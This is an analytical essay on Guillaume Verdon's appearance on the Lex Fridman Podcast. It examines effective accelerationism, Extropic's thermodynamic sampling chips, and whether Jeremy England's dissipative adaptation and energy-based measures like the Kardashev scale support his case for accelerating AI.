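# Guillaume Verdon on the Lex Fridman Podcast (#407): the thermodynamic case for accelerating AI

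## The interview, the man and the movement

Guillaume Verdon is a physicist who worked on quantum computing for about eight years and then founded Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI. Under the name Beff Jezos, he also runs the X account that launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to speed up technological progress, above all in AI. On 29 December 2023, the AI researcher and podcaster Lex Fridman published a conversation with him, *Guillaume Verdon*, as episode 407 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Its chapter list covers nearly three hours, with topics ranging from thermodynamics and the dangers of AI to aliens and the meaning of life. Fortune (2023) reported on the episode the next day and summarized the movement's position as the belief that the only ethically justifiable course is to push technology forward almost regardless of the consequences.

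Many people in the technology industry want faster progress, but Verdon's case for it is unusual because it starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. He claims that physical law favours civilisations that capture more energy, and he uses that claim to argue for a policy on AI.

### Why December 2023

Earlier that month Forbes had revealed that Verdon and Beff Jezos were the same person. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that reporters matched recordings of his public talks to Beff's voice in live audio rooms on X. They also went through company filings and his private Facebook account, and contacted his investors. They told him that his identity was of public interest because the Beff account had just reached 50,000 followers. Verdon then confirmed that he was Beff because, he says, they had him cornered.

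He thinks this was wrong because the pseudonym let people judge his ideas apart from his job and record, and protected him from the AI executives he was criticising, who now know where to apply pressure. But readers also learned that a leading opponent of heavy AI regulation was running an AI hardware company with outside investors. People reasonably want to know this sort of thing about an advocate, even though it doesn't make his arguments any worse.

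The interview also followed a crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In November its board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within a week. Verdon told Fridman that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology", meaning the wish to slow AI down, and he took the episode as proof that a few people at the top of a hierarchy can bring all of it down. The board gave a different reason for the dismissal, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

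### From black holes to thermal noise

Like many physicists, Verdon began by looking for a theory of everything. He studied black holes, which pack information as densely as physics allows, and wondered how they encode it. That question led him to treat the universe as one large computation, and then to take up quantum machine learning, which runs learning algorithms on quantum computers so that a model of a molecule can itself be quantum mechanical. At the University of Waterloo he helped start TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for this work. He later joined X, the secretive research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet.

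Verdon lost patience with quantum computing. He says the expected arrival of useful machines kept slipping, until the timelines began to look like those of nuclear fusion. The machines also have to be protected from almost every disturbance. He describes quantum error correction, the standard remedy, as an algorithmic refrigerator that keeps pumping disorder out of the computer. He compares doing ordinary machine learning on such a computer to sending a parcel across town by rocket.

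Meanwhile he had come to think that physics at the very small and very large scales misses most of daily life. Proteins, liquids and living bodies sit in between, where things fluctuate, and thermodynamics describes them. So he left Alphabet, moved back in with his parents, sold his car, bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and started work on a computer that would use the fluctuations. In the same period he started the Beff Jezos account, where he tried out the same physics on economies and societies.

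### The physics behind the vocabulary

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer knows about it. If W is the number of arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is a constant. A drop of milk in coffee spreads and never gathers again, because very few arrangements of the molecules keep the milk in one place and enormously many spread it through the cup. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this to say that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

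Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At a fixed temperature T it is F = U − TS, where U is the total energy. Hot coffee in a cold room could drive a tiny engine. Once the coffee has cooled to room temperature, the energy it lost is still in the air but can no longer drive anything. The cup and the room are then in equilibrium, the state in which no further net change happens by itself.

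A living body stays out of equilibrium by taking in free energy as food and giving off heat. It raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than it lowers its own. Fridman asks why such pockets of order should arise at all. Verdon answers that they are good at producing entropy. A person, for example, gives off far more heat than a rock of the same mass. He relies on dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends to settle into forms shaped by the energy it has absorbed and dissipated.

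### Effective accelerationism

Verdon dates the movement to late 2021 and early 2022, when he saw pessimism about technology spreading online. In 2022, he and a co-founder known only as Bayeslord published its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that it describes as quickly put together. *Notes* claims that life arises from thermodynamics, that evolution is a special case of the same principle, and that intelligence is a faster form of adaptation. It describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful ones, as another form of intelligence.

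This leads to what Verdon calls the techno-capital machine, a single system of humans, technology, capital and ideas that adapts in order to grow. Each part puts selective pressure on the others. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood et al., 2025), the main hardware paper from Verdon's company, happens to describe a good example. Engineers built GPUs for graphics, researchers later found that they suited machine learning, and others then designed language models specifically for them. Investment in data centres further entrenched the pairing. Nobody planned this sequence, and in Verdon's view planning it would have been impossible.

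In a footnote, Verdon and Bayeslord credit Nick Land with treating capitalism as a form of intelligence before they did. Land is a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process. Hyperstition, one of Verdon's favourite terms, also comes from Land's circle and means a belief that helps to make itself true. In a bank run, for example, a bank fails because enough depositors expect it to. Verdon thinks that expecting doom helps to bring it about, and that expecting a better future does too.

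This accounts for the movement's use of jokes. If beliefs shape outcomes, spreading a belief has practical effects, and jokes help it spread. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism about the future". The parody of Jeff Bezos's name is part of that effort, as are "doomer" and "decel", the movement's insults for people who expect catastrophe from AI or want it slowed. The effort fits a little awkwardly with the physics, because if the laws of nature already favour growth, it isn't obvious why growth needs a publicity campaign. As far as Verdon answers this, he says the laws make a grander future more probable but don't guarantee it, so people can still help or hinder it.

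The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Parts of effective altruism give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe, and e/acc's founding notes single out the movement's "anti-AGI factions". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists effective altruism and AI safety as e/acc's chief adversaries and finds e/acc clearer about what it opposes than about what it wants. Even so, e/acc had won over some prominent people, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

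Fridman says e/acc's followers see themselves as a counterweight to the cautious view of AI. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, similarly presents it as a "cultural counterforce" to movements for degrowth and against AI. Someone could support a counterweight while thinking that the right speed lies somewhere in the middle. The founding notes go further, with a call to follow the "will of the universe" and hasten a "technocapital singularity", the limit towards which the whole process of adaptation runs. Verdon presents e/acc in both ways, and a critic who answers only one of them will seem to have missed the point.

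### What Extropic has built

Extropic puts Verdon's interest in thermodynamics to an engineering test. By the time of the interview, the company had raised a seed round of $14.1 million. An ordinary chip uses energy to make sure that a 0 stays a 0. At very low power, noise makes the output of transistors fluctuate at random. Much of modern AI consists of drawing random samples from a learned probability distribution, and Extropic's idea is that a chip might use this noise to draw them. The company calls such a machine a thermodynamic sampling unit. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) defines it as a device whose inputs set the shape of a distribution and whose outputs are samples from it.

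The basic part is the pbit, a small circuit whose output flips randomly between two values, +1 and −1, with a control voltage setting the odds. On a chip, each pbit takes its odds from its neighbours:

P(xᵢ = +1) = σ(2β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ))

Here Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between pbits i and j, hᵢ is pbit i's built-in bias, β is an overall scale, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. After many updates of the whole grid, it produces each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E), where E is the pattern's energy. Training the machine means choosing the links so that patterns resembling the data have low energy.

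Earlier designs of this kind could be very slow to sample from. A model that fits pictures of both dogs and aeroplanes well, for example, has two deep valleys of low energy with a high ridge between them, and a sampler that moves in small random steps may take an extremely long time to cross it. Jelinčič and colleagues avoid this by chaining several simpler models, each of which removes some of the noise from an image, so that no single model has to represent all the valleys and ridges.

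They estimate that such a machine could match GPUs on a simple image test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. They multiply eight denoising steps by 250 rounds of updating per step, a grid of 70 by 70 cells and about 2 femtojoules per cell update, which gives roughly 20 billionths of a joule per image.

No chip has produced that figure. The team simulated the machine on GPUs, measured only the circuit that generates random bits in the laboratory, and modelled the other energy costs. They say their method understates what GPUs really consume, so the comparison is fair to GPUs in that respect. But the test images were small black-and-white pictures of clothing. For small colour photographs, the team had to add a conventional neural network to translate the images into binary form, and the estimated saving shrank to about a factor of ten. The smaller figure seems the better guide to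 what mixed systems might achieve in the near term, although the team calls the hybrid a naive first attempt and expects to improve on it. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, which covers the paper's publication in the journal *npj Unconventional Computing*, also stresses that scaling to larger AI workloads remains unsolved.

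Extropic has working silicon. According to the company's *Thermodynamic Hardware*, its first prototype, X0, dates from early 2025 and can sample from simple probability distributions. The company built X0 into a desktop research platform, XTR-0, and has shipped units to early users. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) reports that the company's engineers have also run small programs on XTR-0 and published the experimental results.

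The larger chip, Z1, is at an earlier stage. By summer 2026 Extropic had taped it out, meaning that it had finished the design for manufacture. The design has 269,568 pbits, each linked to sixteen neighbours, and a power draw below one watt. Customers are due to get early access in 2027. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), published on 4 September, covers the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It claims energy savings of more than 100 times over an Nvidia H100 GPU for small transformer-like models that split their work between Z1 chips and conventional processors. This is again an estimate, and the company calls the study preliminary.

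In July 2026 the company also announced a non-binding letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million (Extropic, 2026). Verdon had told Fridman that he wanted "separation of AI and state". A research grant to a small chip designer is very different from the government-backed AI cartel he was warning against, but it does bring his company closer to the state than that slogan suggests.

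Other firms are doing similar work. *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a rival, Normal Computing, where a team led by the physicist Gavin Crooks computes with natural vibrations in electrical circuits. The founding notes of e/acc cite a theorem named after Crooks.

The chips do not test Verdon's philosophy, though, and Extropic could succeed completely without providing evidence for it. Z1 draws its samples from a state of thermal equilibrium, which is textbook statistical physics, whereas Verdon's claims about life and civilisation concern systems far from equilibrium.

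### The argument in four steps

Verdon moves back and forth between physics, economics and politics in the interview, and he never sets the argument out in order. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Physics favours growth. Arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are, Verdon says, exponentially more likely. Life, economies and civilisations therefore tend to expand.

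2. Growth is therefore the right goal. A civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to forecast in detail, and the laws of physics are the only guide to its future that Verdon trusts. People should speed up in the direction those laws point, which means climbing the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by the power they use.

3. AI serves growth. It gives people intellectual and practical leverage that they lack on their own. Those who combine with it will prosper, and those who refuse it will fall behind.

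4. Open competition is the safe way to build AI. Customers will not pay for systems that behave badly, particularly if whoever deploys a system is liable for what it does. And as long as open-source models stay close behind the leading companies, no firm or government can use AI to dominate everyone else.

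## Does physics favour growing civilisations?

Early in his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon calls arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and give off more heat "exponentially more likely". He credits Jeremy England with the theory, and a few minutes later he concludes that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically". In the transcript he attributes this to "equilibrium thermodynamics", probably a slip, since he had just described life as out of equilibrium. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* likewise claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

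The exponential comes from a real equation, but that equation compares a process with the same process run backwards. Verdon instead compares a growing civilisation with other possible futures, and justifying that comparison requires much more than the equation.

### The Crooks relation

Take a molecule in water at temperature T. Random collisions keep knocking it from one arrangement to another. At equilibrium, an arrangement x with energy E(x) turns up with a probability proportional to e^(−E(x)/kT), and jumps from x to y are exactly as frequent as jumps from y to x. If P(x→y) is the chance that a molecule in x jumps to y, then

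e^(−E(x)/kT) × P(x→y) = e^(−E(y)/kT) × P(y→x)

and therefore

P(x→y) / P(y→x) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q = E(x) − E(y) is the energy the molecule loses, which enters the water as heat. In 1999 Gavin Crooks showed that the same ratio holds along a whole path even while an outside force drives the system, provided that the reversed path runs under the reversed force.

At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of one molecular collision. A process that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely than its reverse, and one that releases 20 kT is about 490 million times more likely. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of e/acc's physics on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of billiard balls stopped by friction. A single ball releases something like 10²⁰ kT as it stops, so nobody sees one start rolling again using heat from the cloth.

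Suppose a molecule in state A can turn into B, releasing 10 kT of heat, or into C, releasing 20 kT. It must first cross an energy barrier, which is 5 kT high for B and 15 kT high for C. The chance of crossing a barrier falls exponentially with its height, so the molecule turns into B about 22,000 times as often as into C, even though turning into C releases more heat.

The molecule does end up in C eventually, because C has the lowest energy and the molecule sooner or later climbs back out of B. But if reaching B takes one second, settling in C takes about fifteen years. If C's barrier is another 20 kT higher, it takes more than seven billion years. Paper on a library shelf can likewise sit there for centuries, even though it would give off a great deal of heat by combining with the oxygen around it.

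So the heat released doesn't determine how fast something happens, or which of several things happens first. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises the same difficulty for England's theory: a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than completely different paths from the same starting point. England once told Quanta Magazine that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill", but many rocks remain on hillsides even though physics favours their rolling down.

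### The price of making a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, moved from single molecular paths to things that a biologist can count. Let I stand for all the arrangements of a flask that contain one bacterium and its food, and II for those that contain two bacteria. Each path from I to II obeys the Crooks relation. If s is the total entropy that a path produces, in units of k, then averaging over the paths gives

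⟨e^(−s)⟩ = P(II→I) / P(I→II)

The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

⟨s⟩ ≥ ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)]

For something that copies itself at rate g and falls back into its ingredients at rate δ, the minimum entropy production becomes ln(g/δ). Making durable things quickly therefore requires producing at least a certain amount of entropy. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), a note on England's paper, rederives his relation between forward and backward probabilities from deterministic rather than random dynamics, which suggests the foundations are sound.

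In the preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), England calculates the least heat the bacterium *E. coli* must release when it divides. Reversing a division would require one cell to break down into the food it was made from. A cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together. Each bond lasts about 600 years in water, while the cell divides in 20 minutes. From these figures, England calculates a minimum of about 75 kT of heat per bond, and he allows at most another 10 kT for ordering the loose ingredients. The real bacterium gives off about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum. MIT News, reporting on the published paper, gives a looser figure of at most about six times the minimum.

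The same reasoning distinguishes between RNA and DNA as molecules that might have started life. An RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. That is more than the reaction can supply, so DNA could not have copied itself in this way at that speed.

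These results set the minimum heat a process must release, but they don't show that releasing more brings any benefit. A builder who needs at least 10,000 bricks for a house does not get a better house by ordering 50,000. *E. coli* is a difficult example for Verdon, because England is struck by how little heat it wastes. If nature favoured heat as such, one would expect a fast-growing bacterium to waste much more.

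Even the link between heat and growth rates may not hold. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's method but rejects the usual reading of the result. Kolchinsky extends the bound from one replicator to a population of n and gets

σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

where σ is the entropy produced in building one copy. For a given replicator σ is finite, while ln n grows without limit, so the inequality has to fail once the population is large enough. The culprit is the assumption that each replicator falls back into its ingredients at a fixed rate. If a molecule makes copies of itself by reacting with its ingredients, the true reverse needs two copies to meet, and that happens in proportion to n² rather than n.

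Organisms die by decaying into waste, which is a separate process from the reverse of birth, and Kolchinsky finds no universal relation between the heat and the rates of two separate processes. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) points out that organisms also give off heat constantly through their metabolism, whether or not they reproduce.

### Dissipative adaptation

Verdon's claim rests more directly on *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the England paper that the e/acc notes draw on. Here the subject is any collection of particles under an outside drive, such as light or shaking, and England does compare one outcome with another. Rearranging the Crooks relation gives the chance that a driven system goes from A to B:

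P(A→B) = e^(−ΔE/kT) × P(B→A) / ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩

ΔE is the energy of B minus that of A. P(B→A) is the probability that the system returns from B to A under the reversed drive, which reflects how easily it can move between the two states. W is the work the drive does on the system, and the brackets average over paths from A to B. If the system absorbs a lot of work on every path to B, the denominator is tiny and B becomes exponentially more likely. This is the closest thing in the physics to what Verdon told Fridman.

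It holds only if the other factors, which can be just as large, stay the same. In the molecule example there is no drive, so W is zero. The energy factor favours C over B by 22,000 to one, but the return journey from C is 490 million times less likely than the return from B. Multiplying the two factors leaves B ahead by 22,000 to one, as before. In the work factor, the few paths that absorb the least work dominate the average, so this factor favours a state only if the routes to it absorb work reliably.

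To get around this, England hypothesises that a system of many particles has so many possible arrangements that a huge number of them should have about the same energy and be about equally easy to reach. Among those, the work the system absorbed on the way to each one would determine how likely it is. He presents this as speculation that has to be tested in particular systems. Energy from the drive would lift the system over a barrier, and the system would then lose that energy as heat, so it couldn't easily get back. Over time it would accumulate changes that happened while it was good at absorbing energy.

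But a system that has absorbed energy in the past isn't necessarily good at absorbing it now. A wine glass that shatters when a singer hits the right note has absorbed energy very effectively, but its shards no longer resonate. England makes this point himself, and he doesn't claim that dissipation must always increase. Close to equilibrium, it can even tend to fall. Ilya Prigogine showed that the steady state there is the one that produces entropy at the lowest rate.

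### What driven matter does

The experiments England cites are encouraging for the modest version of the idea. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon put 40 conducting beads in oil and applied a high voltage. From a random start, the beads tended to gather into branched, tree-like structures that carried more current and dissipated energy faster. Ito and colleagues let silver nanoparticles clump together in laser light with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres. The clumps were 50 to 100 nanometres across, and the wavelengths they absorbed best shifted towards the laser's. England counts this as tentative support.

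He also tested the idea with Kachman and Owen by simulating a toy chemistry in which particles react with one another under a rhythmic force. The system drifted towards structures that resonated with the force, and the extra work these absorbed helped to stabilise them. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) extends the theory to a quantum model with three energy levels and finds that the best-adapted state is the one whose history includes the most absorbed work.

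All of these systems are small, and in each the researchers chose both the parts and the drive. They show that matter can become tuned to a steady source of energy without natural selection. None of them shows matter finding new sources of energy, or getting better at finding them without limit, as a growing civilisation would have to. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* describes dissipative adaptation as still somewhat controversial even as an account of molecules.

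### From molecules to civilisations

Verdon applies the principle at every scale, up to the universe. The principle requires surroundings that absorb heat and an outside source of work. A shaken Petri dish has both, and so does the Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* observes, the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so this mechanism can't make the universe favour anything.

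Even on Earth, it's hard to see why physics would favour life. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a leaf or on bare soil. A forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but so would a field of black lava. Mercury absorbs roughly as much sunlight as Earth and turns it into heat without any living things. If total entropy were what counted, the most favoured outcome would be for matter to fall into black holes. According to a calculation in the LessWrong critique, dropping a bacterial colony's food into any realistic stellar black hole would produce more entropy than the colony could by growing on it.

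The exponential also makes disasters permanent. One division of *E. coli* releases about 350 billion kT of heat, so two bacteria will never merge back into one and its food. A dead bacterium will not reassemble itself either. Irreversibility applies to whatever has happened, including extinction. To show that growth is likely, a theory would have to show that life avoids such dead ends, and we can't infer that from the heat released along the way.

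Organisms do build up useful adaptations, through natural selection. The e/acc notes call evolution a special case of the thermodynamic principle. But *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* stresses that its argument does not rely on copying or inheritance, both of which natural selection requires. Selection spreads traits that help organisms leave more descendants in a given place. Often these traits capture more energy, as when a tree outgrows its neighbours. They can also use less. Some cave fish have lost their eyes, which use a lot of energy, and many bacteria survive hard times as dormant spores.

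The connection is even looser for firms. Investors and customers reward profit, and for most firms energy is a cost. Extropic itself hopes its chips will sell because they would use less energy per computation. Verdon could answer that cheaper computation leads people to do more of it, so total energy use rises anyway. That may well happen, but prices and demand would be the cause, and an economist could predict it without using thermodynamics.

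Nobody can fill in the equation for civilisations. They would have to specify which molecular arrangements count as a thriving civilisation, then estimate how easily the present world could turn into one of them and back. Verdon declines to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and he doesn't estimate the chance of a grander future either. Human energy use has grown enormously over the past two centuries, which is better evidence for his forecast than anything in England's papers. But that evidence comes from one planet, over a period in which people were burning fuel that had taken millions of years to form.

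This is why the LessWrong critique calls the principle weak at prediction. Its writer finds no mistake in England's derivation, but using the principle to predict whether a planet will develop life requires knowing that planet's chemistry in detail, and anyone who knew the chemistry would hardly need the principle. Energy conservation, by contrast, is useful because it holds for a human body whatever goes on inside.

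The principle also provides no way to distinguish a civilisation from a fire. Verdon told Fridman that "life is a sort of fire" that seeks out free energy. A wildfire spreads from tree to tree and gives off heat much faster than the forest did, so it does very well by the standard of dissipation until it runs out of wood. A single self-copying machine that turned a planet into more of itself would be worse than a wildfire, but it would capture free energy very well and might do even better by that standard. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher known as roon raised a similar objection, that one replicator could take nearly everything. Nothing in the Crooks relation or in England's work rules this out, since neither gives any weight to variety or intelligence. Verdon wants competition to prevent such an outcome, but his argument then depends on competition lasting, which the physics doesn't guarantee.

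### The 2026 version: persistence

In July 2026 Verdon restated the argument to the physicist Steve Hsu in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. This version puts less emphasis on heat. He says that systems adapt to maximise their persistence, which requires them to predict their surroundings and to get smarter as those surroundings get more complicated. They also need free energy to maintain themselves. He describes the project as extending Darwinian selection to all matter, and ties progress to a "generalized second law" of thermodynamics. He now calls progress "inevitable", a stronger claim than the one he made to Fridman, that physics makes a better future more likely.

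This makes the wildfire less of a problem, because a system that wastes energy and then collapses no longer counts as a success. It also explains why intelligence would help, since a system that can foresee a threat has a better chance of surviving it.

Verdon draws here on Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for the free energy principle. Friston's free energy is a different quantity from the one in hot coffee. The MIT Press Podcast's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (2026) describes minimising it as, in essence, avoiding inputs that conflict with what the system expects. In symbols,

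F = −ln p(o) + D

where o is what the senses register, p(o) is how probable the system's model makes it, and D, which is never negative, measures the error in the system's guess about the causes. The name comes from mathematics: Friston's F can also be written as an energy-like term minus an entropy, just as thermodynamic free energy can. But F measures surprise, and no quantity of fuel appears in it. Friston's systems keep F low, while Verdon's civilisations try to capture as much free energy as they can.

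Verdon says only that the two are correlated, and this claim has some merit. In an ideal engine, one bit of information about a molecule's position lets the engine extract up to kT ln 2 of work, about 0.7 kT. An animal that predicts where food will be also eats better. But critics of Friston have long objected that an animal can avoid surprises by staying in a dark room where nothing happens. The usual reply is that animals expect to be fed and so have to go out. This explains why they look for food, but not why they would want ever more of it.

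Persistence and energy use can also conflict. Verdon compares a person with a rock, which gives off far less heat but will probably last longer. In England's calculation, DNA outlasts RNA by millions of years, and because of that durability it can't copy itself as quickly on the same fuel. On Manifold, Verdon suggests judging a life form by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and by how long it lasts, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

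He does acknowledge another trade-off. A system has to change to keep fitting its surroundings, but if it changes quickly, it loses the information that made it what it was. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as the same system, almost any outcome can pass as persistence. For example, a company can survive by replacing its staff and products until only the name is left, and a family of bacteria can survive by becoming a different species.

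Verdon told Hsu that he wants to set the theory out in peer-reviewed papers and has teamed up with people from Friston's lab to do it. To support his forecast, those papers would need a measure that can be calculated for a firm or country in advance and that predicts its survival better than its size, wealth and age do.

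## Energy growth as the goal, and the place of humans in it

Even if physics did favour civilisations that capture more energy, people could still want something else, so Verdon needs a reason to value growth. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that the process of adaptation that produced life and civilisation "is good and we should keep it going". He calls this e/acc's core thesis and treats the rest, including free speech and open research, as ways of serving it. He proposes energy as the measure of how well the process is going.

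### Pleasure, money or watts

Verdon describes his quarrel with effective altruism as a disagreement about loss functions, the quantities that machine-learning systems are trained to minimize. In his account, effective altruists count hedons, or units of pleasure, with suffering as a negative. He thinks this leads people to focus on the pain of farmed shrimp, which seems unproductive to him. He thinks it also leads to wireheading, where people stimulate the brain's reward system directly, with an implant or by scrolling TikTok forever, and feel good while they decay. He also rejects GDP as a measure, because the value of a currency changes. He says energy is a physical quantity that "cannot be gamed".

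The worry about wireheading is serious and much older than e/acc. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He argued that most would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. But this only counts against valuing pleasure alone. Many philosophers also value health, knowledge or friendship, and on Manifold Verdon admits he doesn't know whether all effective altruists are hedonists. Nozick's argument also gives no reason to value energy growth instead, since people's objection to the machine has nothing to do with how much energy it uses.

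Energy use can be measured objectively, but it is a flawed measure of progress because it can rise or fall without making anyone better or worse off. A household can double the energy it uses for heating by leaving the windows open. An LED bulb gives about as much light on 9 watts as an old bulb gave on 60, so replacing the old bulb counts as a decline even though nobody has lost anything. Verdon's company, Extropic, similarly hopes to run AI on less energy.

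Verdon has two possible answers to this. On Manifold he defines the quantity that matters as free energy captured and used for the sustenance and growth of civilisation. That excludes the open windows, but somebody now has to decide which uses serve civilisation. Measuring energy can't settle that, since a hospital and a casino may use the same amount of electricity. Near the end of the conversation with Fridman, he suggests multiplying a civilisation's power by the intelligence it gets from each watt, which gives its total intelligence, or "the ultimate good". Efficient chips count as progress by this standard. But nobody has a unit of intelligence that covers a physicist, a company and a program that predicts protein shapes, so he has given up the objectivity that was supposed to make energy a better goal than happiness.

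He also argues that pleasure and pain are only noisy estimates of persistence, so we might as well maximise persistence directly. Pain, for example, warns an animal that it may be about to die. That is a reasonable account of why pain evolved, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a warning. Doctors give morphine to dying patients to relieve their pain, even when the pain is an accurate sign that they are dying.

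Verdon seems to agree when he discusses particular cases. He would rather engineer people's genes for life on Mars than send millions of settlers and let natural selection find the few who can live there, because the others would "suffer and die". If both methods produced the same colony with the same power supply, energy growth would give him no reason to prefer engineering.

### The Kardashev scale

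The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced his scale in 1964, in a paper on detecting radio signals from alien civilisations. A civilisation with more power can run a stronger transmitter, so he sorted them by power:

- Type I uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly what humanity used at the time.
- Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Type III uses the output of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

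The Kardashev scale began as a guide to which civilizations we might hear, and it didn't measure how well they lived. Verdon's Types II and III match Kardashev's, but his Type I civilization uses as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is more than 40,000 times Kardashev's Type I figure, a level humanity passed decades ago.

Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

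K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Each whole step means ten billion times as much power. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, so K is 0.73.

Sagan's Type I is 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times present use. If energy use grew by 3% a year, reaching that level would take ln 500 / ln 1.03, or about 210 years, and reaching Verdon's Type I would take about 306. At 1.5% a year, which is closer to the recent rate, even Sagan's would take about 420 years.

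If energy use kept growing at 3% a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output in a little over 1,000 years and the galaxy's in about 1,900. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of it in time. Verdon acknowledged to Fridman that the speed of light limits growth, which is one reason he doubts that there will be a singularity at any definite date.

Waste heat would become a problem for growth on Earth much sooner. According to a blog post on e/acc's goals that Fridman reads out, nuclear fission is almost certainly the short-term way to climb the scale. Practically all the energy from a reactor ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so reactors producing 10¹⁶ watts would add about 8%. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to radiate, so Earth would warm by roughly 6°C without any added greenhouse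 gases. By the same rough calculation, reactors running at Verdon's Type I would heat the surface to an average of about 85°C.

Verdon would avoid this by moving much of the world's computing into orbit around the Sun, where it would put less stress on Earth. That is sensible, but a civilisation that overheated its planet would have the same K as one that moved its computers into space, if both used the same power.

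### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* applies this to the call to follow the "will of the universe". For example, a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer might decline on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back for younger living things, and then explain the nitrogen cycle in detail. The science may all be correct, but it gives the woman's family no reason to accept the decision.

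Fridman raises a milder version of this concern when he asks whether people should be wary of reducing all human experience to an equation. Verdon replies that people have to obey gravity whether or not they believe in it. He says the same is true of thermodynamics, and that e/acc only points this out and proposes a way forward.

But people who understand gravity build stairs, lifts and parachutes. They have to take gravity into account, and they often do so to avoid falling. Verdon had also just said that his principle is a statistical statement about the future and doesn't put anyone on stiff rails. People often resist statistical tendencies. For example, doctors clean wounds because untreated ones tend to become infected.

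Verdon has a better argument, which is that those who don't grow will lose out to those who do. On Manifold he puts it as "accelerate or die". This argument starts from something most people already want, a future for their families and ideas, rather than deriving a value from physics. Whether growth would secure that future is a factual question.

The record is mixed. Industrial countries did overpower many less industrial ones. When Verdon says that some people will refuse to climb the scale and be left behind, Hsu jokes that they can always join the Amish. But the Amish, who restrict technology and use little energy, double in number about every twenty years, while most rich countries have too few births to replace their populations. Verdon could fairly answer that a technological superpower protects the Amish, but a group with that protection can still leave many descendants without accelerating.

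Verdon also gives reasons for growth unrelated to thermodynamics. He says people cooperate more when the economy is growing than when it is shrinking, and that a larger civilisation could support many more people, to whom he feels a responsibility. It would be odd to dismiss these reasons.

These arguments treat energy as a means, though, so they would give no reason to want more of it if the increase no longer made people more cooperative or better off.

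### Why urge the inevitable?

By 2026 Verdon was calling progress inevitable and telling Hsu that nobody has the power to stop it. This is hard to reconcile with his warning in the same conversation that a world government could freeze AI and leave humanity defenceless against an asteroid, and with his claim that his own movement prevented heavy regulation.

Marxists faced the same difficulty with the revolution. Marx answered that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. Verdon says something similar on Manifold, that progress prevails over a long enough period despite fluctuations, and that people can still choose whether to take part and how much needless suffering to cause. This is consistent, but it makes inevitability much less useful as an argument, because a fluctuation might last for centuries and the progress that eventually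 resumes might belong to somebody else.

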